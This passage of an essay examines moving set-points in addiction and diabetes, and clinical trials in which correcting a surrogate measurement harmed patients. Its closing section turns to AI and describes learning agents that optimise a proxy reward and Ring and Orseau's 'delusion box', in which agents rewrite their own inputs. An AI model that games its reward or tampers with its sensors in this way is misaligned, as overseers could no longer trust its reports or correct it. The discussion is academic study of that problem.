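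The model also reproduces a sign of compulsion. In an experiment reviewed by Ahmed (2012), in *The Science of Making Drug-Addicted Animals*, rats with long or short access to cocaine received electric shocks with the drug during one 45-minute session, and both groups soon cut back. Once the shocks stopped, the long-access rats returned to their earlier rate within the next session, while the short-access rats were still below theirs after three sessions. Keramati and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the deficit. With a higher set-point, the simulated rat has enough need to risk an occasional press and so discovers that the shocks have ended, which a rat with a smaller need may never do.

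A rat can also stop seeking cocaine while its set-point remains high. In another experiment, researchers injected rats with cocaine ten days in a row while the lever did nothing. At first the injections set off bursts of lever pressing, but these gradually faded. In the simulation, the bursts fade because the agent learns that the lever no longer works, while its set-point is still well above 100. Keramati and colleagues predict that such rats would return to their escalated intake within a single six-hour session if the lever delivered cocaine again.

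*A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis* describes a different model of addiction, in which a lower set-point is worse. While the simulated user's behaviour is harmful, the set-point decays as

T = T₀ e^(−kd)

Here T₀ is the set-point when the behaviour last switched between harmful and healthy, d is the number of steps since then, and k is a constant. During healthy behaviour, the set-point recovers as

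T = T₀ + a(1 − e^(−bd))

with constants a and b. One spell of healthy behaviour can therefore raise the set-point by at most a, however long it lasts.

In both models the drift is a side effect of taking the drug, and an agent that foresaw the drift might refuse the drug. Suppose a dose lowers today's drive by 10 but shifts the set-point enough to add 1 to the drive on each of the next 20 days. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the added drive has a discounted total of 7.9, so an agent minimising its discounted drive takes the dose. With a discount factor of 0.95, the total is 12.2 and the agent abstains.

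### Evidence for the set-point, and for its movement

Keramati and colleagues' model predicts that a rat with a higher set-point will start pressing at a lower dose and reach a higher maximum rate of infusions. They found this relationship in data from 17 rats.

They tested the other prediction on 21 rats by cutting the dose from 1 milligram to 0.125 milligrams, without warning, halfway through a two-hour session. Earlier set-point models assume that a rat presses as soon as the drug's effect drops below the set-point. The effect never falls far short, so after the cut the rat should switch to a faster steady rhythm. In the newer model, the rat lets the effect swing above and below the set-point. The effect is already well below target when the weaker dose arrives, so the rat should press in a quick burst to catch up. As the newer model predicts, the first two intervals between infusions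 after the cut were shorter than the later ones.

These results support the idea that rats regulate something like a set-point, and help show how. But neither experiment tracked a set-point as it moved. The evidence that the set-point moves is mainly the escalation itself and its slow reversal. This argument risks being circular because, as Keramati and colleagues concede, there is no objective measure of deviation from the set-point apart from how much drug the animal takes.

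*The dark side of emotion* describes a partly independent measure. Researchers can let a rat work for electrical stimulation of its brain and measure the weakest current it still finds rewarding. A rise in this threshold suggests that the reward system has become less responsive. In rats with access to cocaine for six hours a day, the threshold rose from session to session and had not returned to normal when the next session began. It did not rise in rats with access for one hour a day. The increase came before the escalation in intake and correlated strongly with it.

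This pattern resembles the model, in which the set-point rises because it has too little time to recover. But a higher threshold could also mean that the animal's ordinary level of reward activity has fallen while its target has stayed the same. Either change would lead the rat to take more cocaine. Keramati and colleagues suggest that rats whose intake has escalated may be compensating for reduced activity in one group of neurons in the nucleus accumbens. If so, the deficit is real and the set-point has not drifted.

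Another problem for the model is that a rat must already be in deficit, with h at 0 and a set-point of 100, to find its first dose of cocaine rewarding. Most laboratory rats learn to take cocaine if the dose is high enough, so most would have to start with this deficit. Keramati and colleagues suspect that bare cages leave the animals short of stimulation. They point to Rat Park, an experiment from around 1980 in which rats in a large, varied colony drank much less morphine than rats living alone. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that the isolated rats had the particular deficit the model assumes.

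### Sensitised wanting

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed a different explanation, called incentive sensitisation, in which repeated drug use makes the brain respond more strongly to cues linked with the drug, such as a lever or a place. The cues trigger more and more wanting, even if the user likes the drug less than before. The theory does not require a set-point to move or the user to be trying to correct a deficit.

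*Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021) sorts earlier models of addiction into economic, homeostatic and learning models. Keramati and colleagues combine homeostatic and learning models, so their account explains more than one based on wanting alone. Stronger wanting can explain why a rat takes more cocaine, but not why it takes fewer infusions when each one is larger, or why it pauses when it has had enough.

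In *Incentive Salience, not Psychomotor Sensitization or Tolerance, Drives Escalation of Cocaine Self-Administration*, Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues (2025) looked for the process that best predicts escalation. They gave 37 genetically varied rats ten two-hour sessions with cocaine, followed by several weeks of six-hour sessions. At three points, they gave each rat a fixed dose and measured how far it ran. By the end, 22 rats ran less than at first, a sign of tolerance, and 14 ran more, a sign of sensitisation. The two groups took similar amounts of cocaine throughout.

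The rats' behavior before each session was more informative. For 15 minutes before the levers appeared, a camera recorded how much the rats moved and how often they approached where the cocaine lever would be. The correlation between this activity and total intake was 0.65 during the two-hour sessions and about 0.6 for the first ten six-hour sessions. It then dropped to 0.17, as the less active rats caught up. Ramborger and colleagues conclude that growing attraction to drug cues drives escalation.

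Their experiment is weaker evidence against a shifted set-point than the title suggests. Running does not measure how rewarding the drug feels, so a rat could become tolerant to the drug's effect on one and not the other. A rat with a larger deficit might also wait more eagerly by the lever. Ramborger and colleagues acknowledge this and list a shifted set-point among the possible reasons why activity before the sessions increased.

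The theories are easier to tell apart after days without the drug. In the model, the set-point falls during abstinence, so a rat should need cocaine less after a weekend than after a single night. But once the rats had moved to six-hour sessions, they approached the lever area more after two or three days off. Keramati and colleagues also mention evidence that craving grows over days or weeks of abstinence while intake falls. A recovering set-point would therefore roughly explain how much a rat takes, but not its interest in the drug. Sensitised cues may well affect when a rat seeks the drug, while something like a set-point limits how much it takes.

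### An alarm for low blood sugar

The evidence that a threshold moves is much more direct in diabetes, because doctors can measure blood glucose separately from the body's reaction to it. Glucose is the brain's main fuel, and the body has several defences against running short, which *Effects of Hypoglycemia on Cardiovascular Function in Patients with Diabetes* lists in order. In a healthy person, the pancreas stops releasing insulin when glucose falls below 80 to 85 mg/dL. Below 65 to 70, it releases glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose. The body then releases adrenaline, which raises glucose further and comes with warning symptoms.

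People with type 1 diabetes cannot switch off insulin they have already injected, and they gradually lose the glucagon response to low glucose. They therefore depend heavily on adrenaline and on noticing the symptoms in time to eat.

Researchers use a glucose clamp to find the level at which these defences begin. They infuse insulin and glucose together to lower a volunteer's blood glucose in steps, and record when hormones rise and symptoms appear. *Glycaemic thresholds for counterregulatory hormone and symptom responses to hypoglycaemia* combines such experiments on more than 1,300 people. In those without diabetes, the hormone responses began at 58 to 68 mg/dL (3.2 to 3.8 mmol/l), and symptoms appeared only at lower levels. In people with type 1 diabetes, glucose had to fall further before either response began.

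Part of the difference depended on whether a person had impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia, which means losing the ability to notice low blood sugar. The difference did not depend on how long the person had been diabetic, or on HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over the previous few months. This makes it unlikely that the alarm simply adjusts to a person's average glucose.

*Recommendations for recognizing, risk stratifying, treating, and managing children and adolescents* identifies repeated episodes of low blood sugar as the most important risk factor for impaired awareness of lows. Each episode can weaken the release of adrenaline in the next one, so the person gets less warning, is slower to eat, and becomes more likely to have another low. *Severe Hypoglycemia* cites a study that linked the loss of warning symptoms to an adrenaline response two to three times smaller than normal.

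The lost warning can leave very little time to act. Suppose a person's glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL per minute and they will become confused at 50 mg/dL. A warning at 60 gives them ten minutes to eat something, while a warning at 52 gives them only two. Even people without diabetes have a narrow margin, because bodily symptoms such as sweating begin at about the same glucose level as confusion and other symptoms of a brain short of glucose.

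About a quarter of adults with type 1 diabetes have impaired awareness of low blood sugar. Among children and adolescents in one population, the share fell from 33% in 2002 to 21% in 2015. According to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, severe episodes are six times as frequent in patients with impaired awareness. The impairment probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because patients whose glucose is hard to control for other reasons are likely to have both less awareness and more frequent severe episodes.

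This drift is not a Goodhart effect, because nothing rewards the body for silencing the alarm and the patient gains nothing from it. In the cocaine case, by contrast, the rat's pursuit of its target moves the target.

### Restoring the alarm

Patients can often recover their awareness of low blood sugar by avoiding it for two or three weeks. This is good evidence that the lows cause much of the drift, since the diabetes remains and only the exposure to lows has changed. It also suggests that the body can still respond at the earlier level.

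Avoiding lows for that long is difficult with injected insulin. A continuous glucose monitor can help by sounding an alarm at a chosen level, and some pumps stop delivering insulin when glucose drops. Repeated lows do not shift the monitor's threshold, because it is set in a device outside the body. But a person still has to respond to the alarm, and adolescents often sleep through it.

Recovery in the cocaine model is similar, because the set-point returns to normal only if the animal takes little enough of the drug. Keramati and colleagues think this supports advising people with addiction to abstain or keep their use very low. But recovery seems much slower than in diabetes, because after two months of reduced access, Ahmed and Koob's rats were still taking more cocaine than they originally had.

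### Useful adjustment and harmful drift

A moving target is often healthy. In 1988, Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the term allostasis for regulation that changes a variable to meet expected demand, instead of always returning it to the same value. For example, the rats in section 2 warmed themselves before an injection that would cool them. Fever also moves body temperature away from its usual target for a good reason.

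Alarm thresholds can also shift in useful ways. After a week or two of working in the heat, people begin to sweat at a lower core temperature, which helps them avoid overheating. In hypoglycaemia unawareness, the alarm instead becomes less sensitive, and the body stops reacting to blood sugar that is still dangerously low.

Koob and Michel Le Moal borrowed the term "allostasis" to describe addiction. *Drug addiction, dysregulation of reward, and allostasis* describes the brain's reward system as maintaining an "apparent" stability by changing its own mechanisms, but this chronically shifts the reward set-point. In this usage, allostasis can be harmful. Yoshida and colleagues use the word mainly for helpful anticipation, and note that an agent with a fixed set-point can produce it by predicting what will happen to its body. A shift can therefore be called allostatic whether or not it helps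 the animal.

How long a shift lasts is also an unreliable guide to whether it is harmful. Fever ends when the infection clears, while the rats' raised cocaine intake continued for months after their long access ended. But a person can benefit from staying adjusted to heat all summer, and losing the hypoglycaemia alarm is dangerous even if it returns within three weeks.

A better test is to compare two agents that differ only in whether they defend the old target or the new one. The shift is useful if the agent with the new target is more likely to survive in the surroundings it will face. The same comparison works for an alarm's old and new thresholds. Severe episodes of low blood sugar in people with diabetes provide some of the necessary evidence. The cocaine experiments provide less, because they measured how much cocaine the rats took and not how long they lived.

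Set-point error alone cannot provide the answer, because adding the same amount c to the sensed state h and the set-point h* leaves it unchanged:

|(h + c) − (h* + c)| = |h − h*|

An agent that has followed its set-point into danger therefore has the same error as one that has stayed safe. A record of past errors doesn't help, because it looks the same whether the state and the set-point moved together or neither moved. The agent, or whoever looks after it, needs a separate measurement of the state and some knowledge of how that state affects survival.

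An agent that measures its state accurately may still endanger itself if its alarm threshold shifts. Suppose the robot in section 1, which uses one unit of charge per step, has an alarm that sends it back to its charger at 30 units. After many safe returns, it lowers the threshold to 15. If it always works 10 steps from the charger, the change lets it work longer between charges and still dock with 5 units left. If its next job is 25 steps from the charger, it will run out of charge 10 steps short.

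## Clinical trials in which correcting a measurement harmed patients

Medical researchers can use randomised trials to test directly which of two targets better protects patients' lives. They assign patients at random either to treatment towards a normal value or to treatment that leaves them further from it. The groups start out alike, so a large difference in deaths probably comes from the treatment. In several large trials, the patients with the more normal readings did worse.

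These trials can show whether moving a regulated variable towards normal helps a body survive. They are not evidence that a brain would make the same mistake, because a doctor following a protocol pursues the target and the patient's own reward system plays no part.

Doctors had good reason to expect that correcting abnormal readings would save lives, since patients with such readings die more often. But this link can arise either because the abnormality causes harm or because the sickest patients tend to have it. Correcting it saves lives only in the first case, and only if the treatment does less harm than it prevents.

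### Blood glucose in intensive care

Severe illness often raises blood glucose, even in people without diabetes, because the body makes more glucose and responds less to insulin. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* reports that doctors had long known that patients with high glucose died more often, but did not test tight control until a 2001 trial in Leuven, Belgium. The trial enrolled 1,548 patients in a surgical intensive care unit. Doctors used insulin to hold glucose at 80 to 110 mg/dL in one group and at 180 to 200 mg/dL in the other. In intensive care, 4.6% of patients died in the group with the lower target and 8.0% in the group with the higher one.

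In a second Leuven trial, of 1,200 medical patients, tight control of blood glucose reduced complications but not deaths. Many professional organisations recommended tight control, based mainly on these two trials, and hospitals adopted it quickly.

The NICE-SUGAR trial then tested it in 6,104 adults at 42 hospitals. Finfer, Chittock and colleagues (2009), in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*, reported these results:

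| | Target 81–108 mg/dL | Target 180 mg/dL or less |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose | 115 mg/dL | 144 mg/dL |
| Average insulin per day | 50 units | 17 units |
| Patients with glucose of 40 mg/dL or less | 206 (6.8%) | 15 (0.5%) |
| Deaths by day 28 | 670 (22.3%) | 627 (20.8%) |
| Deaths by day 90 | 829 (27.5%) | 751 (24.9%) |

Tight control brought glucose much closer to normal, and about one extra patient died for every 38 treated. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in the death rate was 0.4 to 4.8 percentage points.

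Dangerously low glucose, the most obvious cause, may not explain all the extra deaths. Under tight control, 191 more patients had severely low glucose and 78 more died. If severe lows caused every extra death, they killed about four in ten of those 191 patients, yet the hospitals reported no long-term consequences of the lows. Milder lows may have contributed, and the true number of extra deaths may be well below 78. Cardiovascular deaths account for 76 of the 78, which might mean that the extra insulin harmed the heart or blood vessels. Finfer and colleagues did not collect the data to test this and left the cause open.

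The Leuven trial compared normal glucose with levels near 190, while NICE-SUGAR compared it with 144, so a harm that begins only above 180 would show up only in Leuven. Patients in NICE-SUGAR also received most of their calories through the gut, whereas many patients in earlier trials, including Leuven, received them through a vein.

The TGC-fast trial, published in 2023, closely resembled the Leuven trial but omitted early intravenous feeding. It randomised 9,230 patients to a blood glucose target of 80 to 110 mg/dL, with a computer algorithm guiding insulin doses, or to insulin only when glucose rose above 215 mg/dL. By day 90, 10.5% had died with tight control and 10.1% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Severely low blood glucose was rare in both groups, at 1.0% and 0.7% respectively. The benefit in Leuven may therefore have depended on how the hospital fed its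 patients, and some of the harm in NICE-SUGAR may have depended on how doctors reached the target.

Pooled results also make it less certain that tight glucose control caused the extra deaths in NICE-SUGAR. *A Patient-Level Meta-Analysis of Intensive Glucose Control in Critically Ill Adults* (Adigbli, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined individual records from 20 trials. In hospital, 27.3% of patients died with tight control and 26.8% with conventional control, and the confidence interval ran from a 4% fall in risk to a 7% rise. Severely low glucose was more than three times as common with tight control. The evidence is therefore strong that aiming for normal glucose in intensive care causes dangerous lows and doesn't save lives, but weaker that it increases deaths.

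The best blood glucose target also depends on which outcome is being considered. Tanaka, Yatabe and colleagues compared four target ranges across 37 trials in *The optimal glycemic target in critically ill patients*. A target of 144 to 180 mg/dL ranked best for avoiding death and low glucose, while 110 to 144 mg/dL ranked best for avoiding infection and kidney injury.

### Haemoglobin in kidney disease

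Haemoglobin is the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen. Healthy kidneys release a hormone, erythropoietin, that makes the body produce red cells. Diseased kidneys release too little, so haemoglobin falls and the patient becomes anaemic. Anaemic patients are more likely to have heart attacks and strokes, and to die. Manufactured versions of the hormone reliably raise haemoglobin, and doctors were so confident this would help patients that the designers of major trials thought a placebo group unnecessary or even unethical.

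Singh, Szczech and colleagues (2006), in *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease*, compared two haemoglobin targets in 1,432 patients who were not on dialysis. In this trial, known as CHOIR, both groups received epoetin alfa. The target was 13.5 grams per decilitre (g/dL) in one group and 11.3 in the other. Haemoglobin rose by 2.5 g/dL in the high-target group and 1.2 in the low-target group. Over a median of 16 months, 125 patients in the high-target group died, had a heart attack or stroke, or were hospitalised for heart failure, compared with 97 in the low-target group. Quality of life improved about equally in both groups.

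CHOIR has some weaknesses. The doctors and patients knew the targets, more than a third of the patients left early without having had one of these events, and none of the four kinds of event differed significantly between the groups on its own. *Normalization of hemoglobin level in patients with chronic kidney disease and anemia* reports the companion CREATE trial of 603 patients, which found no significant effect of targeting the normal range on cardiovascular events.

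The TREAT trial was larger, lasted longer and had a placebo group. *A Trial of Darbepoetin Alfa in Type 2 Diabetes and Chronic Kidney Disease* (Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues, 2009) followed 4,038 patients for a median of 29 months. One group received a long-acting form of the hormone, with a haemoglobin target of 13 g/dL. The other received a placebo, with the hormone as a rescue treatment if haemoglobin fell below 9 g/dL.

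| | Hormone (2,012 patients) | Placebo (2,026 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median haemoglobin during treatment | 12.5 g/dL | 10.6 g/dL |
| Death or cardiovascular event | 632 | 602 |
| Death or kidney failure | 652 | 618 |
| Stroke | 101 | 53 |
| Blood clot in a vein | 41 | 23 |
| Patients who had a transfusion | 297 | 496 |

The treatment reduced transfusions and slightly improved fatigue, but it nearly doubled strokes. The small differences in the two combined outcomes could easily be due to chance.

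Skali, Parving and colleagues (2011), in *Stroke in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus, Chronic Kidney Disease*, looked for the cause of the strokes. Among all the patients, the odds of a later stroke were 1.18 times as high for each 1 g/dL less haemoglobin at the start. If low haemoglobin had caused those strokes, raising it by 1.9 g/dL in the treated group should have cut the odds by about a quarter. Instead, raising it with this drug made strokes more common.

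Treated patients who had strokes had a last haemoglobin reading of 12.3 g/dL, compared with 12.5 in similar treated patients who did not. Their blood pressures, platelet counts and drug doses were also alike. This suggests that the drug caused strokes in some way other than by raising haemoglobin too fast or too far, which thickens the blood. The evidence is not conclusive, because nearly everyone in the treated group had raised haemoglobin, and a comparison within that group could easily miss a harm that all of them shared.

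CHOIR also shows how easily a target can look safer than it is. *Secondary analysis of the choir trial epoetin-α dose and achieved hemoglobin outcomes* (Szczech, Barnhart and colleagues, 2008) found that patients who reached their target did better than those who did not, and that among those who reached it, the higher target carried no detectable extra risk. These findings do not establish that doctors should try harder to reach the target.

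But patients were not randomly assigned to reach the target, so those who reached it may have been healthier to begin with. Suppose half the patients are robust, half are frail, and haemoglobin does not affect either group's risk. Robust patients have a 10% risk of a heart attack or death and reach the target 90% of the time. Frail patients have a 30% risk and reach it 40% of the time. The risk is then 16% among those who reach the target and 27% among those who miss it, even though reaching it has no effect on risk. The patients who missed the target in CHOIR also tended to receive high doses of the drug, so the effects of frailty and drug toxicity are hard to separate.

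### Blood pressure in septic shock

In septic shock, an infection makes blood vessels widen so much that blood pressure falls dangerously low. Part of the cause is nitric oxide, a gas that relaxes the vessel walls. The drug 546C88 blocks the enzymes that produce nitric oxide, so researchers hoped it would restore blood pressure and save lives.

In an early trial, the drug held average arterial pressure at or above its target of 70 mmHg while patients needed less of the usual drugs for raising it. It also reduced how much blood the heart pumped and how much oxygen reached the tissues. *Cardiovascular effects of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor* nevertheless reported that these changes caused no substantial harm.

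The next trial, reported in *Critical Care Medicine* in 2004, measured survival in 797 patients who received the drug or a placebo on top of standard care. Doctors adjusted the dose to keep blood pressure between 70 and 90 mmHg. By day 28, 59% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 49% on the placebo, or about one extra death for every ten patients treated. The investigators stopped the trial early.

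A simple relation explains how pressure can improve while the patient gets worse. Ignoring the small pressure in the veins,

arterial pressure = blood flow × resistance of the vessels

Suppose a patient's heart pumps 8 litres of blood per minute against a resistance of 7.5 units, which gives a pressure of 60 mmHg. A drug narrows the vessels and raises the resistance to 12.5 units, and because of the greater load the heart pumps only 6 litres per minute. The pressure rises to 75 mmHg, which is inside the target range, but blood flow falls by a quarter. The tissues also receive a quarter less oxygen, unless each litre of blood carries more than before.

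The side effects fit this explanation. Patients on the drug had more heart failure, reduced heart output and high pressure in the lung arteries, and a larger share of their deaths was cardiovascular. Low blood pressure in septic shock is dangerous, and doctors still treat it, but they need a treatment that raises pressure without reducing blood flow too much.

The same compound, under the name tilarginine, later failed in patients whose hearts were too weak after a heart attack to maintain their blood pressure. Patient Care's *ACC TRIUMPH Kills Tilarginine* gives 30-day death rates of 48% with the drug and 42% with placebo, a difference that could be due to chance.

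### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. They often don't notice these beats, but they are more likely to die suddenly from a disturbed heart rhythm. In the 1980s, doctors had drugs that could suppress the beats, and it seemed reasonable that using them would prevent some of the deaths.

The body regulates glucose and blood pressure towards a target, but not extra heartbeats, which are a warning sign. Suppressing them could save lives only if they trigger fatal rhythms, and might do nothing if they merely show that a heart is damaged.

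The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (CAST, 1991) was an unusually direct test because doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress. The final report on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, covers 1,498 patients followed for an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
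|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled deaths, and most of the additional deaths were of the kind the drugs were meant to prevent. The investigators could not identify the mechanism. A common explanation is that these drugs slow the electrical signal through the heart. In a scarred heart, or one that is losing its blood supply again, a slow signal can circle back and set off a fatal rhythm.

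Doctors could not have predicted these deaths from milder problems, because fainting, non-fatal rhythm disturbances, new heart attacks and heart failure were equally common in both groups. Before a patient on one of these drugs died, a doctor would have seen a calmer heart trace and no new symptoms.

A third drug, moricizine, did no better. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a later account of the project, explains that investigators stopped testing it after too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on it and survivors seemed unlikely to benefit later.

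### Four ways for a correction to do harm

The effect of a treatment on survival has two parts, which a simple equation separates:

total effect = (change in the reading × effect of each unit of change) + effect by other paths

Suppose a drug raises a reading by 5 units, and each unit saves 2 lives per thousand patients. The correction then saves 10 lives per thousand. If the drug also kills 15 per thousand in a way unrelated to the reading, the net effect is 5 extra deaths per thousand. A score based on the reading includes only the 10 lives saved. Section 2 likewise assumed that nothing outside the drive affects survival.

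An effect of the drug other than correcting the measurement best explains the harm from 546C88, because the investigators measured the fall in the heart's output. Such an effect is also the likely cause of harm from the drugs in CAST and a plausible cause of the strokes in TREAT.

A correction can also harm by removing a protective response. Each unit of correction then does harm, even if the treatment has no side effects. Fever during an infection may be one such response. Raised glucose in severe illness might be another, since it could help supply the brain and immune cells, but none of these trials establishes that. TGC-fast counts against a strong version of the idea, because treatment lowered typical morning glucose from about 140 to 107 mg/dL without a clear rise in deaths.

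The normal value may be the wrong target for a sick person. People with long-standing diabetes are used to high glucose, and a level that is normal for others may be too low for them. The glucose guideline from SCCM, a society of intensive care specialists, notes that observational data favour targets closer to each patient's usual level, but calls for trials before recommending such targets. NICE-SUGAR offers little support for the idea, because tight control was not clearly more harmful in patients with diabetes than in others. CHOIR suggests that the normal haemoglobin range is too high a goal for people with kidney disease, but patients needed extra drug to reach that goal, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

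The last danger is overshoot. Holding glucose near its normal value leaves less room for error, because the lethal limit is much closer below the normal range than above it. Suppose a patient's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 mg/dL. With an average of 144 mg/dL, about 1 reading in 60,000 falls to 40 or below. With an average of 115, which is closer to normal, about 1 in 740 does, making such a severe low roughly 85 times as likely. Better control can narrow the spread, as the algorithm in TGC-fast appears to have done, and this makes the same target much safer. The target becomes more dangerous when a patient loses the warning symptoms of low glucose, because nobody corrects the overshoot in time.

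### Costs that come after the reading improves

A reading usually improves before the harm occurs. In NICE-SUGAR, the typical patient spent only about four days on the glucose protocol. The tight-control group had 43 more deaths than the comparison group by day 28, a difference that could have been due to chance, and 78 more by day 90. Four weeks of follow-up would therefore not have shown significant harm. Many of the later deaths probably came long after treatment, but not all, because some patients stayed on the protocol much longer than four days.

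The harm took longer to appear in TREAT. Haemoglobin rose early and differed between the groups within a month, but Skali and colleagues describe a late increase in strokes. For most of the first year, blood tests would have suggested to a doctor that treatment was going well.

A low discount factor makes an agent ignore such delayed harms. But even a doctor who cared as much about a stroke in two years as about one today would have trouble learning of this harm from experience, because it is uncommon as well as late. TREAT's figures imply that a doctor with 42 patients would see about two strokes in two and a half years if the patients took the drug, and about one if they took a placebo. Nobody could tell from those two strokes that the drug had caused one of them, while nearly every blood test would show that the drug was working.

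The harm sometimes appeared quickly. The excess deaths on moricizine came within two weeks, and 546C88 had clearly raised deaths by day 28. In both cases, investigators could recognise the harm only because they had a comparison group. Patients with septic shock often die even when treated, so one more death would not have seemed suspicious.

### Trials in which closer control helped

Closer control can also save lives, and its benefits sometimes take as long to appear as the harms did in TREAT. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), published in 1993, enrolled 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes. Intensive insulin treatment lowered their HbA1c to about 7%, versus about 9% with the usual treatment of the time. After an average of six and a half years, intensive treatment had cut the risk of eye disease by 76% in people who had none at the start. It also made severe low blood sugar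 about three times as common.

The researchers kept following these patients after the trial. The two groups' glucose levels soon became similar, but the earlier difference still mattered. After an average of 27 years, 43 people from the intensive group had died, compared with 64 from the other group. After only the first year, the harms of intensive treatment would have seemed to outweigh its benefits, because it caused more episodes of dangerously low glucose and had hardly any visible benefit.

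The SPRINT trial, published in 2015, assigned 9,361 adults without diabetes but at high risk of heart disease to a systolic blood pressure target of either below 120 or below 140 mmHg. After a year, their pressures averaged about 121 and 136. Investigators stopped the trial early, after about three years, because the lower target was saving lives, with 155 deaths compared with 210 in the higher-target group. The lower target also caused more fainting, low blood pressure and sudden kidney injury, but these harms did not outweigh the benefit.

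High glucose and high blood pressure damage blood vessels directly over many years, so reducing them removes a cause of disease, whereas the extra heartbeats in CAST may have been only a sign of disease. The treatments also differed from those in the harmful trials. Doctors in SPRINT could choose among several kinds of blood pressure drug, so the result depended less on any one drug's side effects, and patients in DCCT replaced a hormone that their bodies could no longer make.

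Aiming for a normal reading can also be unsafe when treating a long-term condition. The ACCORD trial of 2008 lowered average glucose in people with type 2 diabetes, aiming for a normal HbA1c of below 6%. Of the 10,251 participants, 257 died in the group with this target and 203 in the group with a target of 7.0 to 7.9%. Investigators stopped treatment to the lower target early.

DCCT and ACCORD started from different places. A small calculation shows why this could matter. Let x be the distance of a reading above normal, starting at 4. Suppose the damage from the reading is x², and that treatment does 2 units of harm for each unit by which it lowers the reading. The total harm is then

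x² + 2(4 − x)

Without treatment the total is 16. It falls to its lowest value, 7, at x = 1, then rises to 8 at x = 0. Moving most of the way to normal helps a great deal, but the last step does slightly more harm than good, and an agent that minimized only x² would still take it.

DCCT's intensively treated patients also aimed for normal glucose, but their average stayed well above normal, and the comparison group's was much higher. This may partly explain why they benefited. Differences between the trials in age, type of diabetes and treatment probably also contributed, and ACCORD did not establish which mattered most.

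### How medicine tests a surrogate endpoint

Haemoglobin, blood pressure and extra heartbeats are surrogate endpoints when a trial measures them in place of outcomes that matter to patients, such as survival or stroke. Surrogates let researchers run smaller and shorter trials, but researchers need evidence that improvement in a surrogate predicts improvement in the outcome before relying on it.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test. The treatment must affect the surrogate, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. In addition, once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell them nothing more about the outcome. If T is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, this last condition is

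P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

For a measurement to stand in fully for a patient outcome, the treatment must affect that outcome only through the measurement. This condition failed badly in CAST, where patients on the drugs died more often than the suppression of their irregular heartbeats would predict. It also failed in TREAT, where treated patients had more strokes despite haemoglobin levels usually associated with fewer.

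The condition is hard to confirm. A trial may be too small to reveal a second path, and patients with the same surrogate value on different treatments may differ in other ways, as the robust and frail patients did in the example above. A surrogate that meets the condition for one drug may also not meet it for another.

Researchers therefore compare many trials, estimating for each how much the treatment changed the surrogate and how much it changed the outcome. If trials with larger changes in the surrogate consistently show larger benefits, and this holds for treatments that work in different ways, the surrogate can help predict the result of a new trial. Blood pressure does well on this test, and regulators accept a reduction in it as grounds for approving drugs for high blood pressure.

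Even a good surrogate is valid only for certain patients, treatments and ranges. In early studies, people on dialysis with severe anaemia needed fewer transfusions and had a better quality of life when they took the manufactured hormone. Doctors then gave it to people with milder anaemia and less advanced kidney disease, but in TREAT it did not provide the expected protection. Finfer and colleagues write that a trial that targets a risk factor tests "a complex strategy", whose effects may go far beyond that factor.

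Clinicians still apply targets from trials to kinds of patients the trials did not include. *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients*, a 2025 position statement from the Brazilian Diabetes Society, traces the usual hospital glucose target of 140 to 180 mg/dL partly to NICE-SUGAR. That trial enrolled only intensive care patients, so it did not test the target on patients in ordinary wards, to whom others extrapolated its result. The looser target may well be sensible for ward patients because it reduces the risk of low blood glucose.

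### Doctors' targets and agents' rewards

The doctors in these trials gave a treatment that somebody else had chosen, by rules fixed in advance, rather than learning by trial and error which treatment best improved a reading. The harms therefore show that a proxy can mislead even when nobody is searching for ways to improve it. A learning agent searching with blood pressure as its only reward might have settled on something like 546C88, which brought blood pressure to its target in the early trial and reduced the need for other drugs.

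Hospitals came closer to rewarding the proxy itself. *Quantity Over Quality* describes how an American programme for improving surgical care adopted strict glucose control as a quality measure after the first Leuven trial. The practice spread from surgical patients to others in intensive care. In John and colleagues' terms, the programme was a regulator, the hospitals were its agents and glucose was the proxy for good care. A hospital could raise its score by giving more insulin, whether or not its patients benefited. The pressure was still weaker than that from a learning algorithm, because doctors could see a patient's condition and disregard the target, and some used tight control only rarely.

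Medicine could also correct the proxy. In 2011, two years after NICE-SUGAR, the American College of Physicians advised against intensive insulin treatment in critically ill patients. That change in advice required thousands of patients, a comparison group and a count of deaths. An animal cannot run such a trial on itself, and a robot that learns only from its own set-point errors has no data on deaths.

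## The delusion box and the agent that values its own survival

A doctor who wants a patient to live gains nothing by rigging the monitor to show normal blood pressure, but an agent rewarded for the reading does. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau ask what ideally rational agents would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. They argue that most would rewrite them, but that a reward-seeking agent would then protect its survival as carefully as an agent that values only survival.

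If they are right, sensor tampering doesn't have to endanger the agent that does it. But their argument depends on the agent earning reward at every step it is alive. Under drive-reduction reward, an agent earns nothing more once its reading is on target, so the conclusion fails.

### Four agents and a box

Ring and Orseau's agents are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying what an agent would do if its intelligence were unlimited.

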